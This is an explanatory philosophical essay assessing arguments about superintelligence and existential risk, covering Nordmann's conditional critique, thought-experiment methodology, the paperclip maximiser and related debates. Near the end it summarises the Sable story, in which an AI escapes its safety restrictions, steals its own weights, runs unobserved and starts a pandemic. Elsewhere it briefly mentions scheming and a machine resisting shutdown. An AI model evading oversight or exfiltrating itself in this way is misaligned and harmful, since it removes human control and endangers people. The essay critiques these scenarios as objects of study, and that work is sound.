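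Narayanan and Kapoor see the same fault in arguments that count all the people, physical or simulated, who might ever live. If that number is large enough, preventing extinction becomes everyone's top priority, however small the risk. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison applies to any defender who relies on Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's "non-zero possibility" of an early superintelligence and on the number of possible future people to make that possibility matter.

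The Pascal's mugging objection fits the tournament's estimates less well. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is about 1 chance in 260, and people routinely pay to protect themselves against smaller risks. The objection also doesn't apply merely because one person's work can reduce a substantial risk only slightly, just as it doesn't apply to one voter among millions. The harder question is whether forecasters have good grounds for the 0.38%. If a forecaster has no better grounds for it than for one in a billion, multiplying it by eight billion lives gives a large number that nobody has a reason to believe.

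## How does an "if" turn into a claim about the future?

Someone who can't put a firm number on the chance of a superintelligence can still reason about what one would do, as long as they keep the "if" in the conclusion. People often leave it out. For example, a speaker supposes that a superintelligence exists, spends an hour on how it might behave, and finishes with what governments should do about it. The speaker has offered no evidence that one will be built, but by then the audience may have begun to expect it.

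In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described this pattern, in which "an imagined future overwhelms the present", in debates about human enhancement and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Writers kept starting from sentences in which the "if" suggested a technology that might one day be possible and the "then" stated a consequence that needed immediate attention. One of his examples is that if machines become more and more able to act for themselves, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible. The careful version would say that we "would need" to change it. Without "would", the change seems to be needed already.

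### Immortality and murder

Nordmann's clearest example is about research on ageing. If people could ever stop ageing and become immortal, they would face the question of whether withholding immortality from someone amounts to murder. Nordmann calls this conditional true and perfectly legitimate. He then describes how it turns into the claim that anyone who doubts that research can bring about immortality "within some relevant period of time" is complicit in murder. It would then follow that everyone has a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

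Both halves of the sentence have changed. The "if" was about a technology and is now about a person who has doubts. The "then" was a question about murder and is now an answer to that question. Someone could accept the original sentence, believe that no cure for ageing is coming, and conclude that their doubts harm nobody.

Nordmann does not name anyone who made the altered claim. He quotes the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing, but de Grey does not accuse doubters of murder in that remark. The example shows how a conditional can go wrong, but not how often this happens.

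A similar change could happen with AI. If a superintelligence were about to escape its makers' control, anyone who blocked attempts to stop it would plausibly share the blame for what followed. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming could agree with that. But they have no reason to accept that their doubt amounts to gambling with everyone's lives, because that claim assumes they are wrong.

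### From supposition to forecast

Nordmann calls the basic mistake "foreshortening the conditional". In 2006 the *Guardian* reported a prediction that within 30 years people would routinely use brain implants and could expect to live to 110, and said this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. But a prediction isn't cautious just because other people have made wilder ones, and Nordmann objects that the assessment didn't draw on any cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

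People also drop the "if" when they extend a trend. Nordmann quotes draft minutes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, per minute in 2006. According to the minutes, with "a similar rate of progress" they might match natural speech by 2020.

The rate meant in the minutes is unclear. If the devices had gained the same number of bits every year, they would have reached 173 bits, or about 22 letters, per minute by 2020. If they had kept improving twentyfold every four years, they would have reached about 180,000 letters per minute. Speech at 150 words per minute is roughly 750 letters per minute, so the forecast fits neither calculation.

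Nordmann denied that any existing trend led from these devices to communicating thoughts at the speed of speech. He was right that the forecast had little support, but it was not wildly wrong. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used brain implants to turn a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, although they decoded her attempted movements rather than her thoughts.

Nordmann also criticizes conflation, which makes a new kind of technology look like more of the same. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had described farming, plumbing, clothes and transport as "attempts by us to transcend our nature", which would make enhanced humans just the next step. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world more manageable for people without changing their bodies. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy came close to conflation when they defended a long chain of "ifs" about AI by pointing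 out that AI already does harm. Optimists make the same mistake if they argue that people will survive superintelligence because they survived the steam engine.

Nordmann also accuses some writers of shifting the burden of proof. In 2006 Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence came from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. They challenged people who oppose both raising and lowering intelligence to explain why the present level is best. Nordmann complains that people who decline to prepare for an unknown future now have to justify themselves, while those who predict it do not.

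He finds the same fault in an essay on machine intelligence that Bostrom published that year. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was "at least as unwarranted" as assuming the opposite. He argued that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we aren't certain" to "both outcomes are equally likely". He compares it to the argument that schools should teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

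That comparison is unfair, because Bostrom does not say that the outcomes are equally likely, and planning for a 2050 without human-level AI does involve an assumption. But when Bostrom writes "could well turn out to be false", he claims more than a bare possibility, and he gives no evidence for it in the passage. Someone could write the same sentence about contact with aliens by 2050. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible". AI's progress since then has made that word hard to defend, but Bostrom could not have used that progress as evidence in 2006.

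Nordmann turned to superintelligence in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), which attacks the idea that accelerating technology will soon transform the world. Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* quotes his argument that technology has not been accelerating. Born in 1956, he thought he had seen less technological progress than his parents had, let alone his grandparents. This argument does address whether the "if" will come true, a question he had accused others of skipping. But it has little bearing on AI, because he made an exception for computing power, which had been doubling every 18 to 24 months.

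### The comparison with global warming

Nordmann contrasts these debates with the one about global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands would be under water within a few decades if current trends continued, they asked whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what might stop it, rather than discussing the ethics of underwater life. Those questions are about the past and present, and Nordmann thinks that people who foreshorten a conditional skip them. For AI, the questions would include how fast systems are improving and what might slow that improvement.

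His history omits climate science. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, long before anyone had shown that people were warming the planet. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the figure at about 3°C. Both supposed a doubling and worked out its effect, so it can be good science to study the "then" before anyone has established the "if".

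But Arrhenius and Charney could rely on the physics of how gases absorb heat, which other scientists could check in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how a superintelligent agent would behave. So the comparison supports assuming such an agent in order to study it, but does not make the results as reliable as a climate scientist's.

### Credulity and unintelligible questions

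Nordmann complains that if-and-then reasoning depends on credulity and sleight of hand, wastes people's limited supply of ethical concern, and raises unintelligible questions.

Nordmann's complaint about credulity applies to people who treat a supposition as a forecast. He accepts that philosophers can learn from unlikely stories, such as Descartes's story of a demon who deceives all our senses, because they don't believe the stories. So he should not object to someone who keeps the "if" and argues only that a superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic. The complaint applies once that person demands a costly law and can't say why such a machine is likely enough to justify it.

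Nordmann also suggests recognising reasonable extrapolations by signs such as whether they underwrite research that somebody is already funding. Superintelligence does well on this test today, since companies are spending heavily to build it, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. But people also fund goals that can't be achieved, as the rich patrons of alchemists did. The test gives us a reason to examine what the companies are promising, as Nordmann wanted people to do with visions of the future.

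The complaint about unintelligible questions is mostly about enhancement. Nordmann thinks we can't imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so we can't judge whether a different humanity would be better. He wonders whether a crowd of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King would start beating one another up. People avoid this difficulty by breaking a human being into separate traits and asking for more of each, so "smart" becomes "smarter" and "strong" becomes "stronger".

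This complaint has little force against arguments about catastrophe, because we don't have to imagine being another kind of creature to know that we would rather not be killed. It has more force against promises that people will be happier once they merge with machines. It also gives us some reason to distrust confident descriptions of what a superintelligence would think, although predicting that it would resist being switched off does not require imagining its inner life.

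### Whether ethics can wait for evidence

In 2008, Roache answered Nordmann's complaint about wasted concern. She argued that if ethicists refused to discuss speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance. Governments and companies must decide which research to fund before they know what it will produce. By the time a technology is certain to work, they may already have made many of the choices ethicists could have helped with. She thought a ban on speculation would also rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

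Roache argues that asking whether a scenario is speculative distracts from asking what would do the most good, which can include preparing for a severe but unlikely outcome.

Suppose a committee can spend a month on one of two problems. The first is certain to harm 1,000 people, and a month's work would protect 10% of them, or 100 people. The second has a 1% chance of harming a million people, and a month's work would protect 2% of them if it happened. Work on the second problem would therefore protect an expected 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 200 people, so the committee should choose it. But if that work would protect only 0.5% of them, the expected number falls to 50, and the committee should choose the first.

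Attention is scarce, as Nordmann says, but to decide how to use it, the committee also has to estimate how much its work would help. That is especially hard when the danger comes from a machine nobody has seen. The philosopher Don Howard adds in *Apocalyptomania* that if we treat extinction as an infinite loss, the loss outweighs every possible benefit, however unlikely extinction is. As with Pascal's mugging, the problem comes from assuming unlimited stakes, and Roache's argument does not need that assumption.

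Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, replied that people who recommend preparing for remote possibilities forget opportunity costs. Ethicists were discussing the privacy problems of devices that could read thoughts. Doctors could already use deep-brain stimulation to help patients with Parkinson's disease, and it can alter moods and even personalities, but specialists in the ethics of nanotechnology had mostly overlooked it. Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it. When philosophers debate the dangers of a technology, they make its promises more believable.

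Nordmann and Rip recommended paying more attention to the quality of promises, because scientists, journalists and policymakers have little incentive to check them. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, quotes Nordmann's proposal that a committee of historians and statisticians assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth. Nordmann and Rip also wanted ethicists to discuss particular nanotechnologies separately, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. The same advice would help with AI, because "AI" can mean face recognition, a chatbot or an imagined superintelligence, and evidence that one of them is dangerous may have no bearing on the others.

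Roache can accept all these recommendations. Checking promises is part of working out what would do the most good, and she does not have to believe that ethicists were spending their time well in 2009. She disagrees with Nordmann and Rip about whether an unlikely scenario can ever deserve time that a present problem could use, and the committee's choice shows that it can.

### Exploring without forecasting

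Grunwald, who studies the ethics of technology, takes a position between Roache's and Nordmann's. He accepts speculation about future technologies, provided people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. But he calls it explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with what to do about practical problems. For example, a story about immortal people can help us understand what we value about a life that ends, even if no one ever becomes immortal.

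Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, gives similar reasons for continuing to speculate. Speculation can reveal values that people would overlook, help them see an issue in a new way and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

Grunwald's distinction suits the conditional argument about superintelligence better than the argument that catastrophe is coming. A philosopher can explore what an agent with strange goals would do, but a campaigner who wants governments to ban the agent needs knowledge about the world. The distinction doesn't settle how much evidence is needed before exploration can justify action, which is often what people disagree about with AI. A comparison in The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* helps a little. Bioethics began after doctors had been treating patients for thousands of years, while specialists in the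 ethics of nanotechnology had much less to study. AI is somewhere in between, because researchers can examine today's systems but have to infer how a superintelligence would differ.

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow, because people study the future in at least four ways. Each has a counterpart in the debate about superintelligence:

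- Prediction: estimating when someone will build a superintelligence.
- Strategy: choosing a future to reach or avoid, such as one without superintelligence, and planning the steps towards it.
- Exploration: comparing several possible futures without claiming to know which will happen, as Cappelen and colleagues do when they describe ways humanity might survive.
- Criticism: asking who promotes a picture of the future, what they assume and whose interests it serves.

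Nordmann's complaint about credulity applies mainly to prediction, and to plans that depend on it. The last approach is close to his own.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who cite Nordmann on foreshortening, took this critical approach to identify the assumptions in academic writing about existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they checked the other 188 for relevance and kept 110, then dropped 29 more while reading them. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

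Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk. Many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by games and benchmarks. A considerable share define dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness. One divides history into the time before and after machines become conscious. The researchers object that these papers tend to assume machines will acquire such states, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed this for decades. They also found that papers often shift from AI to artificial general intelligence without defining it well.

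Bareis and colleagues then looked at how the papers treat time and probability, and found that calculations were very common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gives a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years. They think such numbers make guesses look precise and their authors look like experts. A few papers go against this trend. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence will run into resource shortages and physical limits, and that extraordinary claims about it need extraordinary evidence.

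Bareis and colleagues' last question was about the conditions AI depends on, including chips, data centres, money and politics. Almost none of the papers discussed these conditions, and most described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, and that policymakers need not give them priority. They still think speculation is useful because it can free people from habitual ways of thinking, but they want it to start from known facts about the world.

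They turn their findings into a heuristic, a list of questions for judging claims about existential risk from AI. The table condenses the questions and applies them to Carlsmith's argument about planning systems that seek power.

| Question | Carlsmith's argument |
|---|---|
| Does the writer compare AI with people, or rely on games and benchmarks? | He compares systems with the best humans, but at tasks that bring power in the real world |
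| Does the writer define AI by speculative qualities such as consciousness? | No, he defines the systems by their abilities, their planning and their model of the world |
| Does the writer present the risk as something we can calculate? | Yes, he multiplies six probabilities to get about 5% |
| Does the writer discuss economic, material and political conditions? | Partly, since he considers the cost of the systems, the incentives to use them and people's attempts to correct them |
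| Does the writer, or the writer's organisation, have an interest in drawing attention to AI? | He wrote for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the dangers of AI |

We can use the heuristic to find where an argument needs support, but not to determine whether that support exists. Carlsmith's probabilities, for example, may create false precision, but they also let readers see which step they doubt. An organisation's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check its evidence rather than reject it.

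Bareis and colleagues show that many authors fail to defend their assumptions, but that is not enough to show that their concerns are "wishful worries". A paper that ignores the supply of chips gives us little reason to expect a superintelligence, but it also gives us little reason to think a chip shortage will prevent one. The finding about consciousness affects only some arguments, because a machine does not have to feel anything to carry out a harmful plan. Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many", "some" or "almost no" instead of giving counts, so it is hard to tell how many papers each criticism applies to.

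Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and reports that had not been peer reviewed, although they note that such work dominates the debate. The choice makes sense given that they wanted to examine work that had met academic standards. But it excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Karnofsky's essay on large populations of AI systems, and searching only the two databases misses much of the technical research that AI companies publish themselves. They acknowledge that critics of the existential risk literature also seem to publish elsewhere.

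The review by Bareis and colleagues also covers the literature only up to September 2024, more than two years ago. It includes nothing from 2025 or 2026, when Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. *AI 2027*, also from 2025, may be wrong in its forecasts, but it discusses at length the conditions that the review found missing, including computing power, the finances of AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China. The review is therefore good evidence about part of the academic literature up to its search date, but much weaker evidence about the best arguments available now.

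### Whether future AI crowds out present harms

Bareis and colleagues share Nordmann's worry about scarce attention. Their example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for powerful AI models and made companies liable for harm. A legislative analysis described the bill's aim as preventing catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics said such proposals drew lawmakers' attention away from the damage AI was already doing.

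*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, sets out this "distraction argument" in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies focus public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm AI does today.

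Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does, since the release could have increased both investment and fear. AI executives were powerful before they began discussing extinction, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the risks of their products.

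They found little sign that politicians had forgotten about present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cited a December 2023 analysis in which the researcher Erich Grunewald found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and public interest in the subject had grown or held steady.

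This evidence counts against a large distraction, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. Suppose a newspaper printed 100 articles a year about present harms from AI before ChatGPT, and now prints 250 about present harms and 150 about extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but without the talk of extinction the paper might have printed 300 articles about them, or only 200. We would need to know that number to measure the distraction, and we can't work it out from the rise in coverage alone.

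The evidence also comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and much of it is American. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it no longer shows what the United States government is doing about present harms. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2023 to pause training of the most powerful AI systems. Under Bareis and colleagues' heuristic, that is a reason to check the evidence carefully. But critics who say existential risk is a distraction have to show that it has reduced attention to something else, and Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it has.

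Reducing AI's present harms and preventing extinction sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues accept that cleaning offensive or biased material out of training data may help people now and do little to prevent extinction. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many should check hiring software and how many should test whether new models can help people make weapons. Other measures serve both purposes. If companies had to report serious accidents, for example, the regulator could use the same reports to learn about discrimination and about systems that resist human control.

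## How do philosophers of science judge thought experiments?

A thought experiment is an imagined situation that someone works through to find out what would happen in it, or what we should think about it. Stories about superintelligent machines are thought experiments in this sense. Nordmann had no objection to philosophers learning from stories that nobody believes, such as Descartes's deceiving demon. Physicists learn from such stories too. At 16, Albert Einstein wondered what he would see if he caught up with a beam of light, and this puzzle later helped lead him to the theory of relativity.

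Thought experiments can also mislead. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flew on, that was not the edge, and if it bounced back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite. He reasoned well, but he had not noticed that he was assuming a finite space must have an edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) explains that space could be finite and still have no edge, just as you can walk round a circle forever without reaching an end.

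### Galileo's falling bodies

Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo challenged this with a thought experiment about a heavy cannon ball and a light musket ball. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, considers it perhaps the most beautiful ever devised. Let v(H) be the speed at which the cannon ball falls, v(L) the speed of the musket ball, and v(H+L) the speed of the two tied together.

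1. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster, so v(H) > v(L).
2. The slower musket ball should hold the cannon ball back, so v(H+L) < v(H).
3. But the tied balls weigh more than the cannon ball alone, so v(H+L) > v(H).
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the supposition on line 1 is false.

Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed, which removes the contradiction. This is true in a vacuum. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, where there is no air, and they landed together. On Earth, as Brown points out, a cannon ball lands before a musket ball, and Galileo probably never dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa to check.

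Galileo's argument proves less than it seems to. *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020), which translates it into formal logic, relies on a principle that Galileo never stated. The argument also does not rule out some rival theories. In honey, a ball twice as heavy as another of the same size sinks about twice as fast, once we allow for buoyancy. Galileo's argument does not refute this, because the tied balls differ in size and shape from either ball alone. It refutes only the rule that speed depends on weight alone.

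Brown imagines another rival theory, in which red things fall faster than blue ones. Tying two red balls together does not make a redder ball, so this theory does not lead to a contradiction. Galileo could refute Aristotle's rule by reasoning alone, but people had to observe falling objects to learn that colour makes no difference.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, thinks a thought experiment is an ordinary argument told as a story. He therefore sees no real puzzle in how Galileo could learn about the world through a thought experiment, without observing it. In his view, thinking can only rearrange what we already know, so a thought experiment is as good as its premises and the steps that follow from them. The picturesque details do not matter. When Einstein imagined a physicist in an elevator,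 for example, his conclusion would have been the same whether the elevator was steel or wood.

Norton's main evidence is that he has been able to rewrite every scientific thought experiment he has examined as an argument. He compares people who credit thought experiments with special powers to people impressed by a clairvoyant whose every revelation is in their old school yearbook, when the obvious explanation is that she has read it.

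Brown disagrees, at least about Galileo and a few similar cases. Galileo used no new observations when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own, and the new theory is not a truth of logic, as the example of the red balls shows. Brown concludes that people can sometimes perceive a law of nature directly, much as the logician Kurt Gödel thought we perceive mathematical objects. Norton replies that we know when to distrust our eyes, for instance in poor light or at a great distance, but have no idea when to distrust this other kind of perception. Brown answers that people sensibly trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how vision works.

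The physicist Ernst Mach had suggested an explanation between these two. He thought that people pick up a large store of "instinctive knowledge" from experience and that thought experiments help them use it. His favourite example came from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin. Stevin imagined a chain lying over a frictionless wedge with one steep side and one gentle side. It is hard to tell whether the chain will slide. He then imagined joining its ends with more chain, which hangs below the wedge in a symmetrical curve. If this closed loop began to slide, it would slide for ever, and we know from experience that nothing does that. The added chain pulls equally on both sides, so the original chain must have been balanced too.

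The philosophers Nancy Nersessian and Tamar Szabó Gendler have developed similar ideas. Nersessian holds that in a thought experiment we build a mental model of a situation and run it to see what happens. Most people cannot say offhand how many windows their home has, for example, but they can find out by picturing each room. Gendler adds that a contradiction like Galileo's shows that one of our beliefs is false without showing which, and she thinks that picturing the case helps us decide. Norton agrees that the contradiction doesn't show which belief is false, but doubts that picturing the case is a reliable way to decide.

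Norton's own account has critics as well. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by the standards of an empiricist like Norton, a good logical form can never fully justify a thought experiment. But his method suits arguments about superintelligence better than the others do. If thought experiments draw on stored experience, we should expect to be bad at imagining a superintelligence, because nobody has met one. We are likely to picture some mixture of things we have met, such as ambitious people, loyal dogs and computers that crash. Whether we picture a tyrant or a kindly professor will affect how frightened we are, but it won't teach us much about the machine. Writing out the premises, as Norton's method requires, at least shows where the picture came from.

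### Looking for the opposite answer

Norton has collected pairs of thought experiments that reach opposite conclusions. One pair is about a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v*, which gives it a lift of *mv*. If we double the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If we also halve its rotation speed, it moves 2*m* of air each second at speed *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*. If we keep doing this forever, we end up with an infinitely large rotor that does not turn but still holds up the helicopter.

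A second argument starts with a rotor that is not turning. Such a rotor gives no lift, however often we double its size, so an infinitely large one gives no lift either. The two conclusions cannot both be right. The first argument fails because every rotor in its series is turning except the infinite one, so what is true of the others need not be true of it. We should check for the same mistake when someone argues from "more intelligent systems can do more" to "a system of unlimited intelligence could do anything".

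*On Thought Experiments* (Norton 2004) gives a subtler example. A rod is cut out of a metal plate so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves, then sent back towards the slot at high speed on a slanting path. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction they move, so the rod should pass through easily. But seen from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot should shrink and the rod should get stuck. The rod does pass through, because seen from the rod, the two are at an angle to each other. Some people have concluded that the shrinking is not real because they wrongly assumed that the rod and slot look parallel from both points of view. They changed one thing and assumed that everything else stayed the same.

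Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson suggested that a thought experiment is suspect if people draw contradictory conclusions from it, or if its conclusion begs the question. According to Cohnitz (2004), in *When are Discussions of Thought Experiments Poor Ones?*, a comment on their paper, they thought that most philosophical thought experiments, perhaps all, are poor, and that scientific ones are better.

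The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls many thought experiments "intuition pumps", because they are built to produce a particular reaction. He recommends varying each feature of the story to see whether the conclusion survives. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a ripe tomato, we are inclined to think that she learns what red looks like. Dennett changed the tomato to a bright blue banana. In his version Mary is not fooled, because she already knows what effect yellow would have on her and notices that the banana has a different one. Most people still find Jackson's story more convincing. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a rival story need not be very plausible to weaken the original, just as a defence lawyer need only raise a reasonable doubt.

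The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applies a related test to arguments for avoiding a future technology only because it might lead to disaster. He advises looking for an opposite outcome that is equally possible. A superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one. If both arguments rest only on possibility, they cancel out unless someone gives a reason to think that one outcome is more likely.

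### What imaginary worlds leave out

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected to thought experiments that fail to state their background conditions, because readers have no way to find out what the story leaves out. When a chemist's report omits the room temperature, other chemists can ask about it. Wilkes's main target was the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked what would happen to a person who split in two like an amoeba. Wilkes thought that we could not say, because a world where people divide would differ from ours in too many other ways. We would need to know, for instance, how often people divided and what happened to their marriages and debts.

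Wilkes also wanted thought experiments to obey the known laws of nature, but that rule is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists can learn a lot by asking whether stars would form if gravity weakened with distance faster than it does. They can answer because they know which other laws to keep and how to calculate the result. Her complaint about background conditions is stronger, particularly for stories about society, where one change usually causes many others.

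Philosophers often forget to consider the computing resources a thought experiment would require. The logician Alasdair Urquhart, who wrote the chapter on complexity in Floridi's *The Blackwell guide to the philosophy of computing and information* (2003), has criticised thought experiments that leave them out. A well-known case is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. To cover every possible conversation of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols, the table would need 30¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine involves no contradiction, but nobody could build it, so we learn little from it about the machines people do build.

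The same complaint applies to stories about superintelligence in which the machine wins by working out every possible human response in advance. A defender can reply that machines often succeed without searching every possibility. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

Something can also be physically possible, meaning that the laws of nature do not forbid it, without being technically possible, meaning that people could build it. Kraus reports that one of Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for expecting superintelligence is that physics allows it. Aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable, but physics permitted them and people built them. These examples are all successes, though. Physics also appears to permit a crewed voyage to another star, and nobody knows how to make one. The argument is a reply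 to critics who believe thinking machines are impossible in principle. To show that people will build a superintelligence, a defender needs evidence about what engineers can do, such as how quickly AI systems are improving.

### Bostrom's paperclip maximiser

In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It harms people because they are in the way or made of useful material, not because it hates them.

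Written out as Norton recommends, the argument has these premises:

1. The machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. It keeps that goal whatever happens.
3. It could make more paperclips by using the resources that people need to live.
4. People cannot stop it.

Premises 1 and 2 describe an imaginary machine, so nobody can object that they are false. Premise 3 is plausible on almost any view of the world, since land, metal and energy have many uses. Premise 4 assumes that the machine has power, which Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence does not necessarily bring.

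We can vary the example's features, as Dennett suggests. Replacing the paperclips with staples makes no difference, and even limiting the goal might not. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that the machine has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

Suppose that the chance of a miscount starts at 1 in 1,000 and that each check divides it by ten. If the machine's only goal is a correct count, another check is always worth making. But suppose that its goals also make each check as undesirable as a one-in-a-million chance of a miscount. The first three checks reduce the chance of a miscount to 1 in a million. A fourth would reduce it by only 0.9 in a million, which is too little to justify the check, so the machine stops after three.

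The catastrophe therefore depends on the machine giving no weight to what it uses up. A defender can reply that it is hard to specify all the costs that matter to people, and that a superintelligence would find any we left out. That may be true, but it is a claim about how well engineers can design or train a machine, and the paperclip story is not evidence for it.

Hansson's test gives a similar result. We can just as easily imagine a superintelligence that cares only about keeping people healthy and free, so imagining a paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

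The story is more successful against people who think that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to be kind, or could be dangerous only if it hated us. The philosopher Roy Sorensen observed that many thought experiments refute a claim that something is impossible by describing a case in which it happens. One possible case is enough, however unlikely. Critics such as Müller and Cannon must then deny that the case is possible, and they do, because they expect a generally intelligent machine to reconsider its goal. Häggström defends the story on this point. If he is right, the paperclip maximiser shows that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, which is an important conclusion but not a forecast of what real machines will do.

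### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a much more detailed story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Kraus, it takes up three chapters. A superhuman AI named Sable gets past its safety restrictions, steals a copy of its own weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior), and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself until it is a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and launches probes into space.

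Sable starts with great advantages. When its training ends, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but Kraus points out that the world around it has hardly changed. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt it without scrutiny. No country has meaningful rules for AI. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus thinks these assumptions would be unrealistic today and even less plausible by the time a system like Sable exists, because people could easily have lived through job losses, deepfake scams and bioterrorism by then.

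Yudkowsky and Soares change the AI but leave testing, regulation and public alarm as they are. Wilkes worried about this problem, and the mistake is like the one in Norton's story of the rod and slot. A thought experiment can hold some things fixed. Galileo ignored the air because it was a distraction from his question, which was how weight affects falling. But people's defences affect whether they would survive an attempted takeover, so a thought experiment about their survival cannot treat those defences as a distraction.

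The real world already has much more testing and regulation than Sable's world. The European Union has an AI Act, and in 2025 Google DeepMind published a detailed argument that its models could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals their developers would not approve of.

However, testing does not always work. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the safety researchers Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether an imaginary robotics company could rely on Google DeepMind's argument when deciding whether to use one of its models to write code. They found serious objections that the company could not answer, for instance that the argument depended on Google's own methods of oversight, which the company did not have. An up-to-date version of the Sable story would have to explain how Sable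 passes its safety tests, which is harder than if there were no tests but far from absurd.

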